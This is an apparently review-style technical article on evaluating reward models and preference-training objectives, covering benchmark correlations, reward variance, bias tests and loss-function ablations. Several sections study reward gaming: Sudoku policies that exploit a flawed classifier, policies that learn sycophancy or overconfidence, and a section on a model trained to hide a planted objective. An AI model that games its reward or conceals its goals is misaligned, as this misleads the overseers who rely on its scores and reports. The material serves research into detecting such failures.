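RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In five areas, each prompt comes with one good reply and three bad ones, and the reward model must score the good one highest, so guessing is right 25% of the time. The sixth area tests whether the reward model gives similar scores to several equally correct answers. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs of replies.

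Malik and colleagues had the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 replies to each prompt, then calculated how well it would have done on each test if a given reward model had chosen among them. Reward models that scored higher on RewardBench 2 tended to choose better replies, with a correlation of 0.87. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this selection method, known as best-of-n.

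The correlation would probably be weaker for a developer comparing good reward models for use with a strong language model. The 113 reward models varied widely in quality, which makes any relation easier to detect. Malik and colleagues also deliberately chose a fairly weak language model. When they tried stronger ones, more of the 16 replies were correct, and it mattered less which one the reward model picked.

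### Training on the scores

Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same Tulu model, which started with a test average of 54.1, against each of 17 reward models. Nine reward models that matched the policy scored from 49.8 to about 68.5 on RewardBench 2, and the policies trained on them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. Three other matching reward models scored 42.0 or less, and their policies did clearly worse. The weakest, which scored 6.1, lowered the policy's average to 38.0. Malik and colleagues had deliberately made some reward models bad by reversing preference labels.

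Benchmark scores could therefore be used to identify the bad reward models but not to rank the decent ones. They also did not reveal a mismatch between reward model and policy. Of the remaining five reward models, three were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of Tulu, and two were trained on preference data with different prompts from those used in PPO. The policies trained with these five averaged between 54.5 and 58.5. The reward model with the highest benchmark score of all 17 (72.9) also gave the best results in best-of-n, but its PPO policy averaged 54.5, barely above the starting point. Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same pretrained model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the problem.

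The correlation between benchmark score and PPO results depends heavily on which reward models are included. It is 0.72 over all 17, but −0.72 without the three weakest. For the same 14 reward models, the correlation with best-of-n results is still 0.66. The negative correlation comes from the five mismatched reward models and doesn't show that accuracy harms training. Among the nine matched ones, the outcomes are too close together to show any trend. Malik and colleagues tried four other benchmarks and found the same pattern.

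Frick and colleagues tested nine popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they built a preference dataset by pairing its top-scoring reply to each prompt with another drawn at random, then trained a policy on that dataset with DPO. Users of Chatbot Arena, the public site that produces arena ratings, cast 12,190 blind votes on the trained policies and three unmodified Llama models.

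The best policy gained 38 rating points over the model it started from, implying that people would prefer it in about 55% of comparisons. Four of the nine policies scored 2 to 6 points below the starting model, differences well within the margin of error. Larger reward models were not reliably better. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy, and the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model did better than the 20-billion-parameter model in the same series.

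RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these ratings. Accuracy on a separate set of human votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weakest category of prompts, perhaps because a policy can exploit any area where the scores are wrong. But with only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also picked this measure as the best of many, which makes its correlation look higher than it would in a new sample. Four of the researchers had worked on the two reward models that ranked highest.

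### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Razin and colleagues explain part of the discrepancy between accuracy and training results with reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread across the replies a policy is likely to write. Take a simplified policy that has one adjustable number for each possible reply. In policy-gradient methods such as PPO, the push on the number for reply y is, at the start of training,

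π(y) × (r(y) − r̄),

where π(y) is the probability of the reply, r(y) its reward and r̄ the policy's average reward. If all the likely replies score close to the average, every push is tiny, even if the scores rank the replies perfectly.

Suppose a policy writes a good reply and a bad one with equal probability. A reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 pushes each by 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005. One that scores them 0.9 and 0.1 pushes each by 0.2, 40 times as much. Even if the second model reversed the two scores on one prompt in ten, its average push in the right direction would still be 0.16.

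Multiplying all the scores by 40 would fix the first model in this example, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The problem can remain after that, because a reward model may give nearly equal scores to the replies the policy produces even if its scores vary widely across replies the policy never produces.

For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. They also prove that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes progress arbitrarily slow, while a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can still produce fast progress if it scores one good reply far above the rest. The second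 proof assumes the simplified policy and exact gradients.

In their main experiment, they used a reward model called ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own replies, and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on each of the six. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own replies. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. The policy trained on the compressed scores, which were perfectly accurate, improved much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate scores.

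The sixth reward model was built to make this point, and with so few models it strongly affects the correlations. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with progress. Their result also concerns how fast the gold reward rises. In the first passes, training on a proxy could raise the gold reward more than training on the gold reward did. With longer training on a proxy, however, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, which is the overoptimisation described earlier.

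Reward variance helps reconcile the studies. Best-of-n and the DPO experiment used only the order of the scores, and in both, accuracy predicted the outcome fairly well. PPO also uses the size of the gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that gives clearly different scores to one policy's replies may give nearly equal scores to another's, so low variance could explain the poor results with mismatched reward models. Malik and colleagues did not measure variance, so this explanation remains a guess.

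### Correct verdicts with poor reasons

Reward variance doesn't explain the results of Lai and colleagues, who gave a reward of +1 if the judge ranked the policy's reply above a reference reply and −1 otherwise. They compared two judge models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. During PPO training, the reward rose steadily with both judges. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

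Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the reasons the judges wrote before their verdicts. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the judge correctly picks the kinder reply but gives the reply's bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write lists instead of kind replies. On HelpSteer3, a benchmark with human preferences and comments, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that did not match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

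The fidelity score counts a verdict as correct only if its reasons also match. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B has an accuracy of 74.7% but a fidelity score of 30.6%, while Qwen3-14B has an accuracy of 74.1% and a fidelity score of 44.5%. The fidelity score correlated with the trained policies' results at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone.

Much of that difference comes from RRM-32B. For the other six judges, the published scores give correlations of 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65 for accuracy on the three benchmarks, and 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity still correlates more strongly, but by a much smaller margin, and all six judges derive from just two Qwen3 models. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations and also checked the judges' reasons against them. Its checks agreed well with human ones, but Lai and colleagues compared them on only 53 cases. Developers can't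 compute a fidelity score for an ordinary reward model, because it writes no reasons. Still, the comparison of RRM-32B with Qwen3-14B shows that two scorers with equal accuracy can train very different policies.

### A good teacher may be a poor examiner

A reward model can work well for training or selection but badly as a release criterion, or the reverse. These experiments test only the first use, by measuring how good a policy is after training or selection with the reward model's scores. A release gate uses the scores to decide whether a finished candidate is better than the current model or good enough to deploy.

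Razin and colleagues' reward model ranked replies with perfect accuracy but compressed their scores into a narrow range, and it worked poorly for training. It would still compare two models' replies without error if the developer counted how often each model's reply scored higher and ignored the size of the gap. By contrast, the InternLM2 reward model with 7 billion parameters produced the third-best of the nine policies in Frick and colleagues' human votes. But when they gave it pairs of programs, one correct and one faulty, it scored the correct one higher only 44% of the time, less often than guessing would. A release criterion for coding quality that used its scores could pass the wrong model.

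The best base model for a reward model also depends on whether it is used for training or for release scoring. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, a reward model trained the policy best when both came from the same lineage. They also collected eight language models' replies to 977 prompts, and found that reward models tend to rank the replies of their own base model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models do. A release scorer with this tendency would favour a candidate from its own family over a current model from another, which is a further reason to take the scorer from a different pretrained base.

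Training results also depend on the training settings and the choice of checkpoint. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the checkpoint from several PPO settings that did best on the outside tests. This selection can compensate for a flawed reward model by choosing a checkpoint from before the flaws made the policy worse. A release decision based only on the reward model's score lacks this correction.

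Frick and colleagues also ran a test closer to the examiner's task. They had reward models score replies from 20 well-known language models and compared the resulting rankings with those from 16,038 human votes. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with only 66.6% of individual votes. Its ranking of the 20 models still had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking, because errors on single comparisons largely cancelled out over many prompts.

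This ability to rank models had almost no correlation with how well the nine reward models worked for DPO training. Good training results are therefore weak evidence that a reward model can compare finished models. The ranking result is more encouraging for release decisions, but the 20 models came from many developers and differed considerably in quality. A release gate usually compares two versions of one model, where the true difference may be much smaller and a shared error in the reward model's scores could determine the result.

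### Direct agreement with people

Reward models have quickly become better at agreeing with human votes on individual comparisons. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million preference pairs, selected and corrected with a mix of human and automatic checks. On Frick and colleagues' set of human votes, excluding ties, the smallest model agreed with people 65.3% of the time. The best, which also learned from discarded pairs with their labels reversed, agreed 79.8% of the time. The earlier open reward models they list, some with 70 billion parameters, agreed between 59% and 64% of the time.

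The effect on a release decision depends on where the disagreements fall. Suppose people prefer a candidate in a share w of comparisons, and the reward model agrees with them in a share q, whichever model they prefer. The win rate it reports is then

q × w + (1 − q) × (1 − w).

If people prefer the candidate 55% of the time, a reward model with 80% agreement gives it a win rate of 53%, and one with 65.3% agreement gives it 51.5%. Both win rates are correctly above 50% but understate the gain, so the developer needs more comparisons to detect it.

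Disagreements that favour one model are more dangerous. Suppose people prefer the candidate in only 48 of 100 comparisons. The reward model scores the candidate higher in 12 comparisons where people preferred the other model, and lower in 8 where people preferred the candidate. It agrees with people 80% of the time but gives the candidate a win rate of 52%, so a candidate that people like less meets the release criterion. Collecting more comparisons makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer. A single agreement figure for a whole benchmark can't rule this out, so the developer has to check agreement on the replies of the two models being compared.

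This agreement figure has a more basic limit for safety decisions, because Frick and colleagues removed potentially harmful conversations from their set of votes before using it. Even 79.8% agreement on that set is therefore little evidence of how a reward model scores the replies that a safety gate is meant to catch.

Benchmarks with safety sections fill some of this gap, but their results can differ sharply. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, an earlier reward model from Liu and colleagues' group, scored 96.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2 but 59.9% on the harmlessness part of RMB, another benchmark that tests choices among several replies. RewardBench 2 leaves out types of request on which people disagree about the right response, which may make its safety questions easier. An average over areas can also hide a decline in safety. When Malik and colleagues built a reward model on a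 later version of Tulu, the average score rose from 68.2 to 68.7 but the safety score fell from 89.8 to 86.0.

As a more direct check, a developer could draw many replies to each prompt and have people grade the quality of the 10% that the reward model scores highest. Repeating this with the top 5% and the top 1% shows whether quality keeps rising with the score. If the top 1% are worse than the top 10%, the highest scores are unreliable, and a stricter threshold would select worse replies. For a safety gate, the developer would use prompts that invite harmful answers and count the unsafe replies among those with passing scores.

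## What a reward model can score highly by mistake

If a reward model overrates some feature of replies, its errors favour whichever candidate shows more of that feature. To look for such features, some researchers plant a misleading pattern in the reward model's training data and observe what a policy learns from the scores. Others change one thing about a reply, such as its length or tone, and measure how a trained reward model's score changes.

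### A planted pattern

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) used Sudoku in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* because a program can check whether a grid is valid. Their small policy received the first 36 to 80 numbers of a valid grid and had to write the rest. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the grid was valid. They trained the classifier on 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids. It could tell almost all of these apart by checking only the last nine numbers, because 99.9% of the invalid grids repeated a number there and no valid grid does.

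The classifier correctly labeled 99.9% of test grids. In the first 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy wrote 133,283 grids without such a repeat. Their average reward was 0.98 out of 1, but 92.8% of them were invalid.

Both figures can be true because they describe different sets of grids. Suppose the classifier checks only whether the last nine numbers contain a repeat. Out of 1,000 valid and 1,000 invalid test grids, it accepts all the valid grids and one invalid grid, so its accuracy is 99.95%. The policy can earn a high reward by avoiding repeats in those nine numbers, even if it breaks every other rule. Invalid grids without a repeat there made up about one in 2,000 of the test grids but 84% of the grids the policy wrote.

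A few wrong labels had a similar effect. In another experiment, Pang and colleagues labelled 500 invalid grids as valid in a dataset of a million, and made these the only grids that ended in 7. The classifier was still 99.3% accurate, but it accepted all 1,000 other invalid grids ending in 7 that they tested. During reinforcement learning, the average reward rose above 0.8 and about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7, but fewer than 15% were valid. A policy trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the 500 wrong ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

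The networks in these experiments were tiny, and Pang and colleagues tuned the KL penalty for the highest reward, which makes exploitation more likely. The experiments show that high test accuracy does not limit how many high-scoring replies are bad. They do not show how often this happens with current reward models.

### Changing one feature at a time

Nobody knows in advance which patterns a real reward model has picked up. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five open reward models for several suspected patterns. Three of the models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series described earlier, one comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth is an older model built on a network called DeBERTa. The tests used questions with known answers, so the researchers could change a reply's wording without changing whether it was correct.

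To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues had a language model solve school mathematics problems many times each. For each problem, they kept one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one wrong solution of similar length. The same model then wrote a longer version of the correct solution, averaging 477 words, with the same answer. A reward model without length bias should score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often whether it sees the short or the long version.

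The confidence test put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer and measured how much less often that answer then outscored a plainly stated wrong one. The agreement test added a wrong suggestion to the user's question and measured how often the reward model then favoured the suggested answer. It included only questions on which the reward model had scored the correct answer highest without the suggestion, so a reward model unaffected by the user's opinion would have 0% in the last column.

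| Reward model | Correct solution wins, normal length | Correct solution wins, long version | Accuracy lost to hedging | Sides with user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
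| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

The older model has the familiar bias towards long replies. It does no better than chance when solutions are of normal length, but usually picks the correct one when that one is padded. The four newer models are biased against long replies. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. The penalty for padding, though reasonable in itself, was sometimes large enough to put a wrong answer ahead of a right one.

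A simple correlation would not have shown this. On RewardBench 2, the same four models' scores correlated positively with reply length (between 0.27 and 0.47), perhaps because longer replies there are often better. Only a test that holds correctness fixed can separate the effect of length from that of quality.

Hedging made every reward model less accurate. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, each of the five models scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one less than half the time. When comparing hedged and plain versions of a wrong answer to these questions, the four newer models scored the hedged version higher in at most 6% of cases. A policy can therefore raise its score by dropping hedges, even when they are warranted.

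The size of the agreement bias varied most among the newer models. The Skywork Llama model, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, scored the user's wrong answer above the correct one on 31% of the questions it otherwise got right. A release criterion based on such a score would be poorly suited to detecting excessive agreement with users, which led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.

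Fein and colleagues also found two less familiar biases. When a question listed the possible answers in a sentence, accuracy differed by up to 37 points for DeBERTa and 24 for the newer models, depending on whether the correct answer came first or last. Scores also varied with how typical a reply was of particular language models. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. This last test did not control for text quality, and text typical of one model may also be better.

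A developer can use such measurements to estimate how much of a candidate's gain comes from wording. Suppose hedging lowers a reply's score by 1.5 points, and the current model hedges in 30% of its replies but the candidate in only 10%. The candidate then gains an average of 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 points just by hedging less often. If its total gain is 0.35 points, most of it comes from this change in wording.

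### What a correction removes

Fein and colleagues propose a correction that needs no retraining. It acts on h, the list of numbers from which the reward model's final layer computes a reply's score. They average h over long replies and over short ones, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length 1. The result, p, is a direction that represents length. The correction subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

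h′ = h − α(p · h)p.

Setting α = 1 completely removes the part of h that lies along p. For example, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). Two replies whose h vectors differ only in the first number therefore receive the same score.

The correction worked well for length and hedging. After it, the AllenAI model scored the long correct solution above the wrong one 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%. DeBERTa's figure fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to its result at normal length. The average loss from hedging shrank from 22.6 points to less than 2 for every model, and became a small gain for two of them. The effect of answer order shrank significantly for some models but remained for others.

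The correction worked poorly on the reward model's preference for agreeing with the user. On one set of reasoning questions, the correction cut the rate at which Skywork Qwen 8B sided with a wrong user from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the reward model had got wrong by itself, it accepted the user's correct suggestion only 16.8% of the time, down from 57.0%. The reward model represents agreement with correct and incorrect users similarly, so a correction that removes one kind of agreement also removes the other. Fein and colleagues found no single direction that captured the preference for particular models' styles either.

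The correction also needs tuning for each reward model. In a further test, the researchers attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and checked whether the highest-scoring label correlated with the reward model's reliability on that question. At full strength, the correction raised the correlation for Skywork Qwen 8B from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered it for Skywork Llama 8B from 0.35 to 0.13. At half strength, it left the Llama model's correlation unchanged.

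General accuracy changed little. The five models averaged 70.1% on RewardBench 2 before the corrections and 69.3% with the length, position and hedging corrections combined. Fein and colleagues tested whether accuracy had dropped by less than 5 points. This is a loose standard, because the leaderboard's top five models span about 5 points. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of that gain came from DeBERTa, and no newer model changed by more than 0.2 points.

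### Removing one bias can strengthen another

These tests use existing replies. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) instead asked what happens when a policy trains on a corrected score. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct against the Skywork Llama reward model with GRPO, a relative of PPO, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score per 100 tokens of reply.

The strongest length penalty shortened the average reply from 204 tokens to 170. But the policy's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 out of 1, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither changed in training without the penalty. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have concluded that the penalty worked. Confidence probably rose because hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages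 it, and because the reward model already overrates confident replies.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of replies can rule this out in general, even if the true quality of every reply is known. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction, test replies and test scores, varying only the starting policy. After training, the first policy improves without acquiring a new bias, and the second improves but acquires one. The third acquires a new bias without improving, and the fourth gets worse without acquiring one. The outcome depends on replies that the policy writes only after training, which the test set doesn't contain.

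They also surveyed 30 published corrections for reward-model biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it worked. Five of the corrections, including the one by Fein and colleagues, reduced true quality in at least one setting. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring length, confidence and agreement with the user on the trained policy's own replies, alongside correctness. For a release decision, this means repeating the bias tests on each candidate model, though passing them doesn't rule out bias in features they didn't measure.

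### A high score with an unwanted objective

*Diff Mining* (2026) describes an experiment in which Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. They planted these beliefs deliberately, whereas the policies in the experiments above drifted into biases during training. Two of the beliefs were that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even when it is plainly out of place, and that code in the Kotlin programming language scores lower if it uses a common feature called nullable types. Further training taught the model to hide these beliefs, and researchers then tried to discover its hidden objective.

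If a developer's reward model really favoured chocolate, a model that added chocolate just to raise its score would get the same high score whether or not the chocolate suited the recipe. A high score therefore can't rule out an unwanted objective. Asking the model about its aims is also unreliable when training has taught it to conceal them. *Diff Mining* instead identifies words that fine-tuning has made more likely, which here included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "AI". Because Marks and colleagues planted the beliefs deliberately, the experiment is not evidence of how often ordinary training produces a similar objective.

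### When automatic scorers agree

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models, judge models and evaluation metrics all do the same job of judging the quality of a text. They also share weaknesses, such as reliance on misleading surface features, although researchers on reward models and researchers on metrics seldom cite each other. A developer who checks a reward model's score against a judge model or a metric may therefore get the same mistake from both.

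Gehrmann had several language models judge whether 7,793 summaries were supported by their source articles. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict 89% of the time, but the judge models matched the human labels on only 70% to 74% of summaries. The human raters who labelled the data agreed with each other only 73% of the time, according to the dataset's paper.

Agreement between two judges adds little evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge is right 72% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 60% of cases, and a shared verdict would be right 87% of the time. If they instead agree on 89% of cases, both are right on 66.5% and both wrong on 22.5%. A shared verdict is then right 75% of the time, hardly better than the 72% for one judge alone.

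Some of the judges' apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels, which are noisy. But a model trained specifically for this task matched the labels better than the judges did, so noise probably doesn't explain all of the errors. That model may also have learned the annotators' habits, and Gehrmann leaves open whether judge models have caught up with dedicated ones. He suggests that the two judges agree so often because they rely on similar features of the text, so judge models have the same problem of shared errors as held-out reward models and ensembles.

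### Length-controlled and style-controlled win rates

Developers of public rankings have responded to length bias by adjusting for it statistically. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, uses a judge model to compare each model's replies with those of a baseline. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a formula to its verdicts:

P(model preferred) = sigmoid(model term + length term + instruction term).

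The length term grows with the difference in length between the two replies but levels off when the difference is large. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both replies were equally long. For example, if the only terms are a model term of 0.2 and a length term of 0.38, the raw win rate is 64% and the length-controlled win rate is 55%.

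The adjustment made the win rate harder to manipulate. Dubois and colleagues told a version of GPT-4 to be concise or detailed and compared its replies with its normal ones. Its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its adjusted rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The win rate's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though chance could explain a difference of that size (p = 0.07).

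Some models' scores remained very sensitive to length after the adjustment. An older version of GPT-4 had a length-controlled win rate of 21.6% to 33.8%, depending on its instructions about length. That range is nearly as wide as its raw range of 9.4% to 23.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved another model's controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing the requested length. Adjusting for length also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's replies to a few characters except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The formula treated the losses as effects of length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Restricting the length term reduced this to 12.2%.

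Chatbot Arena applies the same idea to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added differences in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the Bradley-Terry formula. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, and the others were each 0.031 or less. A model with an advantage of one unit in normalised length difference would therefore get 56% of the votes against an equally good opponent. With style controlled, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the adjustment to emoji and emotional tone.

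These corrections rest on observed votes rather than controlled changes to replies, so they can remove real quality along with style. LMSYS cites step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. If a candidate's replies grew longer because they included necessary safety warnings, the adjustment could remove credit for those warnings. A developer should therefore report win rates with and without the adjustment. A gain that disappears when length is controlled may still reflect better replies, so the replies need a closer look.

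Controlling for length and formatting also leaves every other bias in place. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that the preferences of judge models did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. A developer could add hedging to the formula, since software can count hedging phrases. Agreement with the user is harder to adjust for because it is a fault only when the user is wrong, and identifying those cases requires the right answer.

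## What ablations of the training objective show

A reward model's faults affect users through the training objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers as it changes the policy. Developers often alter the objective, for example by switching to another preference loss or adding a penalty. An ablation tests whether such a change helped by changing or removing one part of training and holding the rest fixed. Its result can support a release only if the rest was in fact held fixed and the measure was fair.

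### What has to stay fixed

Both versions must start from the same model, train on the same data and receive equal tuning effort. If a researcher tries twenty learning rates for a new objective and keeps the default for the old one, the comparison largely measures the effect of the extra tuning. The researcher must also evaluate both versions with the same measure, prompts and marking rules.

Two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds give different models, because the seed sets the order of the training examples and other chance details. Repeating each version with several seeds shows how large these differences are. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, describes how easily this check can fail. The software that shuffled the training data ignored the seed, so a model trained with DPO scored exactly 51.18% on a mathematics test with each of three seeds.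 After Li fixed this, the scores were 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%. The average for another objective, SimPO, fell from 43.44% to 38.67%. The original results showed no variation between seeds, but they were off by about 2 points for DPO and almost 5 for SimPO.

### The parts of the DPO loss

To write out the DPO loss for a prompt x with a chosen reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l, define

d = log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)),

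loss = −log sigmoid(β × d).

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant. Each logarithm measures how much more likely a reply has become since training began, and d is the chosen reply's logarithm minus the rejected reply's. At the start, d is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the chosen reply and halves that of the rejected one, d is 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626.

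Most variants change one or more of four parts.

| Part | In DPO | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Each reply's probability is relative to the starting model's | SimPO and ORPO leave the reference model out |
| Length normalisation | None; log-probabilities add up over the whole reply | SimPO divides by the number of tokens |
| Margin | None; any increase in the lead lowers the loss | SimPO subtracts a constant γ from the lead |
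| Shape of the loss | Logistic; it keeps falling as the lead grows | IPO uses a square with a fixed target |

IPO's loss is (d − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.1 it is lowest at d = 5, and a larger lead raises it again. SimPO's loss, with a bar for the average log-probability per token, is

−log sigmoid(β × l̄og π(y_w|x) − β × l̄og π(y_l|x) − γ).

### Objectives that differ only in form

Some of these losses look different but have the same optimum. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) gives a procedure for finding them. Gaikwad writes a pairwise loss as three operations on the difference between two replies' scores: adding a term for each reply, multiplying by a weight, and applying a function such as the logistic. The loss has a unique standard form if the weight depends only on the prompt and the function never reverses the order of two differences. Two methods with the same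 standard form are equivalent.

Gaikwad examined 33 methods. Of these, 25 reduce to 14 standard forms, and ten of those 25 share DPO's form. One of the ten, SPPO, was derived from a two-player game, but after rearrangement its score difference is the same as DPO's.

GRPO has no such form, because it rescales each reward by the mean and standard deviation of the batch. Suppose two replies have rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. In a batch of only those two, their rescaled rewards are 2.0 apart. Adding two more replies, with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2, shrinks the gap to about 0.9, so training favours the first reply over the second less strongly.

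Equivalent objectives rank replies the same way and have the same optimal policy, but their gradients can differ, so training may produce different policies. Gaikwad puts SimPO and ORPO in the same class, yet ORPO scored 15.7 points higher than SimPO in Li's experiment. This is probably because the standard form covers only ORPO's comparison between replies. Li classes ORPO as a method that also includes supervised fine-tuning, and at the model size in this experiment, supervised fine-tuning alone did about as well as ORPO.

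### Twenty variants under the same conditions

Li compared DPO with 19 variants, using the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at the training problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Li ran each loss five times with different seeds and measured the share of 1,319 test problems for which the model's final answer was correct.

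| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62% | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.60% | 1.45 | +2.84 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.36% | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.48% | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.76% | 2.27 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.68% | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23% | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

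With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would pass by chance even if all the losses were equally good. Li therefore divided 0.05 by 19 and required a p-value below 0.0026. Only SimPO met this standard, and it was worse than DPO. ORPO's gain of 4.1 points did not pass.

SimPO's result may be largely due to its settings. Li did not tune the variants separately, and ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. At these values, the chosen reply meets the margin only if its average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the rejected reply's, which makes its tokens typically about 148 times as likely. Training is unlikely to come close to that gap, so the loss would have pushed almost equally hard however well the policy was doing. A different β might have given a much better result.

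### Failing the test does not prove equality

Li concludes that changes to the loss function are worth about 1 point and that developers can safely use plain DPO, but the data don't support so small a figure. The published means and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 6.9 points for ORPO's advantage over DPO. Correcting for 19 comparisons widens the interval to between −2 and +10 points. The experiment is therefore consistent with ORPO being no better than DPO, but also with a gain that most developers would want.

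To show that two losses are practically equal, a researcher has to state in advance how large a difference would matter, then find that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Here that would take far more than five runs. Li states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect. But if both losses varied as much as DPO did, the true difference would have to be nearly 8 points for the design to have that chance at the corrected threshold.

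The size of the noise is also uncertain, since DPO's standard deviation was 2.27 points in this experiment but 0.61 in the three repaired runs described above. Li reports that 12 of the 20 losses ended training with identical loss values for all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the varying accuracies. The safest conclusion is that no variant greatly outperformed DPO in this setting, though gains of a few points remain possible.

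### Rankings that change with model size

Small models take less compute to train, so developers would like to choose an objective using a small model and then apply it to a larger one. Li repeated part of the comparison at four model sizes. Supervised fine-tuning used correct solutions instead of preference pairs, and KTO trains on single replies labelled good or bad.

| Objective | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
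|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
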